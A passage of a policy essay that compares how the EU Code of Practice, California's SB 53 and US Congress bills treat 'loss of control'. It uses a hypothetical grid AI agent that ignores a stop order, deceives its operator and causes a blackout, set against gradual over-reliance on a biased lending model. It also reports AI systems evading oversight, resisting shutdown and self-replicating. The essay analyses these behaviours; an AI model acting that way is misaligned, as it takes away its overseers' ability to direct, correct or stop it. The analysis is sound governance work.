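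The events may have strengthened the link between the phrase "loss of control" and the picture of active loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security leaders before the disclosures and published the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the later incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models" would have influenced the answers, though the survey could not test this. Her wording applies the phrase to incidents that were not losses of control in the full sense. Each time an expert uses it this way, listeners get another example of active loss of control and none of the passive kind.

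Real events haven't ended the argument about scenarios either. Amodei's swarm is itself a scenario, and debate over the plausibility of such stories grew more heated after several executives endorsed slowing down, according to the summary of the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). An incident can prove that a model will exceed its instructions, but we can still only predict how far a more capable model would go.

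Trippenbach and colleagues suggest how real events might make a story more persuasive. They count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the fictional works that changed public opinion. They think it succeeded because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a story like case A should be more persuasive now than it was in 2023.

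Case B has real examples too, such as the Dutch authorities' false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. But slow failures produce such examples less readily. A company can announce that its model broke into a system last month, but a lender whose model refuses the wrong people won't know until somebody checks. The woman refused a loan in the sixth year could make case B easy to imagine if a journalist or regulator found her and enough others like her to show that the model was at fault.

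## Whether laws and company policies leave slow failures out

Critics say that "loss of control" makes officials think of a rogue machine. If they are right, duties written under that heading should fit case A, in which a grid agent ignores an order to stop, but miss case B, in which lenders, employers and ministries gradually hand their decisions to AI systems. This can be checked, because by late 2026 the phrase appeared in a European code, a Californian law and several American bills.

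A rule could define loss of control broadly enough to cover case B and still do nothing about it, if it places the duty on a company that never deals with the lender.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives those companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Yoshua Bengio, who led both international reports, was one of the chairs responsible for its safety and security chapter.

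According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment among the possible causes, along with deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The drafters therefore treated misalignment as one cause of loss of control, not as another name for it. They also included misalignment in a general list of tendencies that could lead to any large-scale risk, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliability.

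Stix and colleagues point out that the Code, unlike the international reports, does not require the loss to be permanent. Case A therefore qualifies even if the engineers disconnect both servers by midnight, provided the agent runs on a model the Code covers. Case B does not qualify, because its lending model follows directions and would stop if told to, and its developers could retrain it if they knew what was wrong.

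Before releasing a model, a signatory must write scenarios for each danger, test the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Independent evaluators must usually run tests too. Signatories therefore have to do much of what defenders of concrete scenarios recommend.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

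- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Loss of control has no deadline of its own. In case A, the five-day deadline would apply if the agent had copied the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, out of secure storage. If it had only used a cloud account to start a second session with the same model, the deadline would depend on the damage. A blackout that ends by midnight is serious but not irreversible, so the two-day deadline probably wouldn't apply.

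Case B could trigger the 15-day deadline, because a model that refuses certain groups may break laws against discrimination. But nobody notices the problem, so the 15 days never start. The report must also give the incident's start date, or the best approximation, and it is hard to say when the loan officers' departures, spread over fifteen years, became an incident.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. The examples they must consider include economic security, discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. Possible sources of risk include the number of businesses using a model, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems. These examples and sources point strongly to case B for someone who already has it in mind.

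However, a risk counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Case B probably fails the first condition, since fairly ordinary software could do most of it. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs said they had written it for about five to 15 companies. They feared that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

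The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that refuse to sign still have a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because that duty comes from the Act itself.

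### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its opening findings list loss of control as a catastrophic risk, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers of large "frontier" models must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The deadline for these reports is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

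A committee analysis from the California State Assembly includes "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" in its list of incidents that count. The law doesn't define loss of control, so in practice whether an incident qualifies depends largely on whether someone is killed or injured. Case A would qualify if the blackout caused a fatal crash at an unlit junction, but not if it only spoiled frozen food. A large enough disaster could still count under a separate item for catastrophic risks.

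Lawyers differ in how they describe this rule. ZwillGen's summary includes behaviour that merely risks a loss of control. A company relying on the summary would report a runaway agent that had hurt nobody, while one following the committee's wording might not.

Case B falls outside the rule on either reading, because a refused loan is not a bodily injury and the lender, which could discover the error, is not a frontier developer. The law also may not last in its present form. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft senators were negotiating in September 2026 would override state AI laws.

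### Two bills in Congress

On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

1. It acts against its instructions or programming.
2. It departs from rules that its designers or operators have set.
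3. It changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission.
4. It goes beyond the scope they intended.
5. It pursues goals they did not intend.
6. It subverts oversight or shutdown.
7. It behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

This comes very close to using "loss of control" as a name for misalignment, and the fifth item is more or less a definition of misalignment. The drawback is that minor failures also count. For example, a chatbot that answers in English after a user's employer has told it to answer in French satisfies the first item. Anyone who counted loss-of-control scenarios this way would quickly find thousands, the kind of false alarm Stix and colleagues worry about.

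Case A satisfies at least the first and sixth items. The lending model in case B arguably satisfies the fifth, because it learned a pattern of refusals that nobody intended. The loss of control would begin long before the decisions became irreversible under this definition, as it would under Chin and colleagues'. But if the model had been accurate, and the lenders, employers and ministries had still dismissed everyone who could check it, none of the seven items would apply, even though people would depend on the systems just as much.

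In the senators' bill, loss of control is one type of "adverse AI incident". Another is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is closer to case B than anything on the European list of compulsory risks is.

The duties, however, fall on companies whose systems took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a system until they complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Training a loan-scoring model takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, so neither its developer nor the lender would have any of these duties. The programme would also assess one system at a time, and a laboratory test of a single model seems unlikely to show how AI could erode a labour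 market.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". The incident must involve a weapon, certain kinds of unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

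The words "single incident" are enough to exclude case B. If the lending model's errors cost 100,000 people $15,000 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but it would come from 100,000 separate decisions made over many years.

Case A is easier to fit into this bill than into California's law. The bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, and it would require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to such incidents. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The grid agent deceived the company using it rather than its developer, so it would have to qualify as a loss of control.

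The House bill would require large developers to explain how they use test results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Internal use would include giving the model a role in AI research, so the bill does cover one kind of delegation, the kind that worried Burnham in November.

Neither bill had reached a floor vote by mid-September 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for one and cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in a letter to congressional leaders. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which was about to begin. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

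### Company policies and the British institute

Companies had made some promises before these rules took effect. Stix and colleagues note that several have committed to test for abilities a model could use to "undermine human control", a phrase from Google DeepMind's 2025 framework. OpenAI has discussed loss of control in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and risks. DeepMind's wording fits case A, but the lending model in case B needs no such ability, so these tests would not catch it.

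A developer may also know who its customers are, which would help. If the lender, the employer and the ministry all built their systems on the same general-purpose model, its developer might be the only organisation that dealt with all three. Signatories to the European Code must keep a description of how their model fits into larger AI systems, as far as they know, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. An official there could use those descriptions to start tracing connections that a banking supervisor would never see, but only if someone at the office thought to request them.

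The Code's chairs praised Britain's AI Security Institute for its success in hiring technical experts, and noted that it has no regulation to enforce. The institute tests advanced models and supports research on alignment and control. AI researchers often use "control" to mean safeguards that would still work if a model were misaligned. The institute's November primer on recursive self-improvement dealt with delegation inside AI companies. The institute could also study how banks and ministries depend on AI, but it could not order a bank to keep its staff.

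### Duties under other names

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, and these do not depend on the phrase "loss of control". The high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, helps employers hire or dismiss workers, or helps public bodies decide who receives benefits. All three institutions in case B use AI in one of these ways. The category also includes safety components in the electricity supply, so the grid agent might also qualify.

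Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, override results and stop the systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The self-employed woman whom the lending model wrongly refuses in the sixth year would also have a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision. The rules on loss of control give her nothing comparable.

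These duties still leave out much of case B. They set no minimum number of overseers, so a lender might comply with one trained officer for thousands of applications. That officer could approve the model's decisions without reading them, as staff at Starbucks Korea reportedly did with their advertisement. Each institution answers for its own system, and nobody has to examine the chain that connects them. The ministry's budget model may not count as high-risk. The duties may also take effect late, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027.

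The table compares the main rules, assuming that the grid agent runs on one of the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developers of the most advanced models | Covered | Not as loss of control, but possibly as a breach of fundamental rights |
| SB 53's incident reports | Frontier developers | Covered if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic | Not covered |
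| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | The faulty model fits the definition, but nobody involved has a duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Covered | Not covered, because there is no single incident |
| AI Act's oversight duties | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Probably covered | Each system separately, but not society's dependence on all of them |

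### Whether the phrase is to blame

The critics' prediction is largely correct, since rules about loss of control cover case A much better than case B. This doesn't show that the phrase caused the difference, and most of the legal texts suggest another explanation.

The conditions that exclude case B usually apply to other dangers too. In the FRONTIER Act, harm from a chemical weapon or a cyberattack must also come from a single incident. California's requirement of death or injury applies to stolen model weights as well as to loss of control. In the European Code, every systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Legislators would probably have written these conditions even without the phrase "loss of control", because they wanted to regulate only a few developers.

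The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that a wider definition achieves little by itself. Its seven items cover the faulty lending model, but the bill wouldn't require anyone in case B to do anything differently. Thinking about rogue AI also didn't stop the two senators from thinking about slower harms, since they put labour markets and civil liberties on the same list.

Another way to test the phrase is to replace it. If California's legislators had written "gradual disempowerment" instead, a developer would have 15 days to report any gradual disempowerment that caused bodily injury. That makes no sense, because a report by one developer on one event is unsuited to a change that takes fifteen years and involves thousands of institutions. "Misalignment" would fit the sentence better but would not help more with case B, since it also draws attention to a fault in a particular model.

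Events have also influenced legislators directly. In July 2026, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models after a cyber incident that Baeza Garcia (2026) calls "unprecedented" in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. They would have had the same incident to respond to whatever the risk was called.

The European Code is the critics' best evidence. Its drafters chose four dangers that every signatory must assess, including loss of control. Six months earlier, the first international report had described a passive form of loss of control, and Bengio was involved in both documents. Yet the Code's examples of what causes loss of control all concern what a model is like or what it does. If the drafters had added over-reliance, every signatory would have had to write at least one scenario in which its customers stopped checking the model's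 work. Now a company may write such a scenario under another heading, or decide that the risk isn't systemic and leave it out.

The text doesn't show whether the drafters thought of a rogue model when they heard "loss of control" or were keeping to the AI Act's focus on advanced capabilities. Either way, a compulsory heading is likely to get more attention than an optional one, especially from an understaffed office. The chairs said that the Commission's AI Safety unit should grow to 100 people and that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

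The drafters could correct the omission without changing the name by adding a phrase to the definition that makes over-reliance part of loss of control. The Commission would also have to accept that a danger can be systemic because of how widely people use a model, not only because of how capable the model is. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027.
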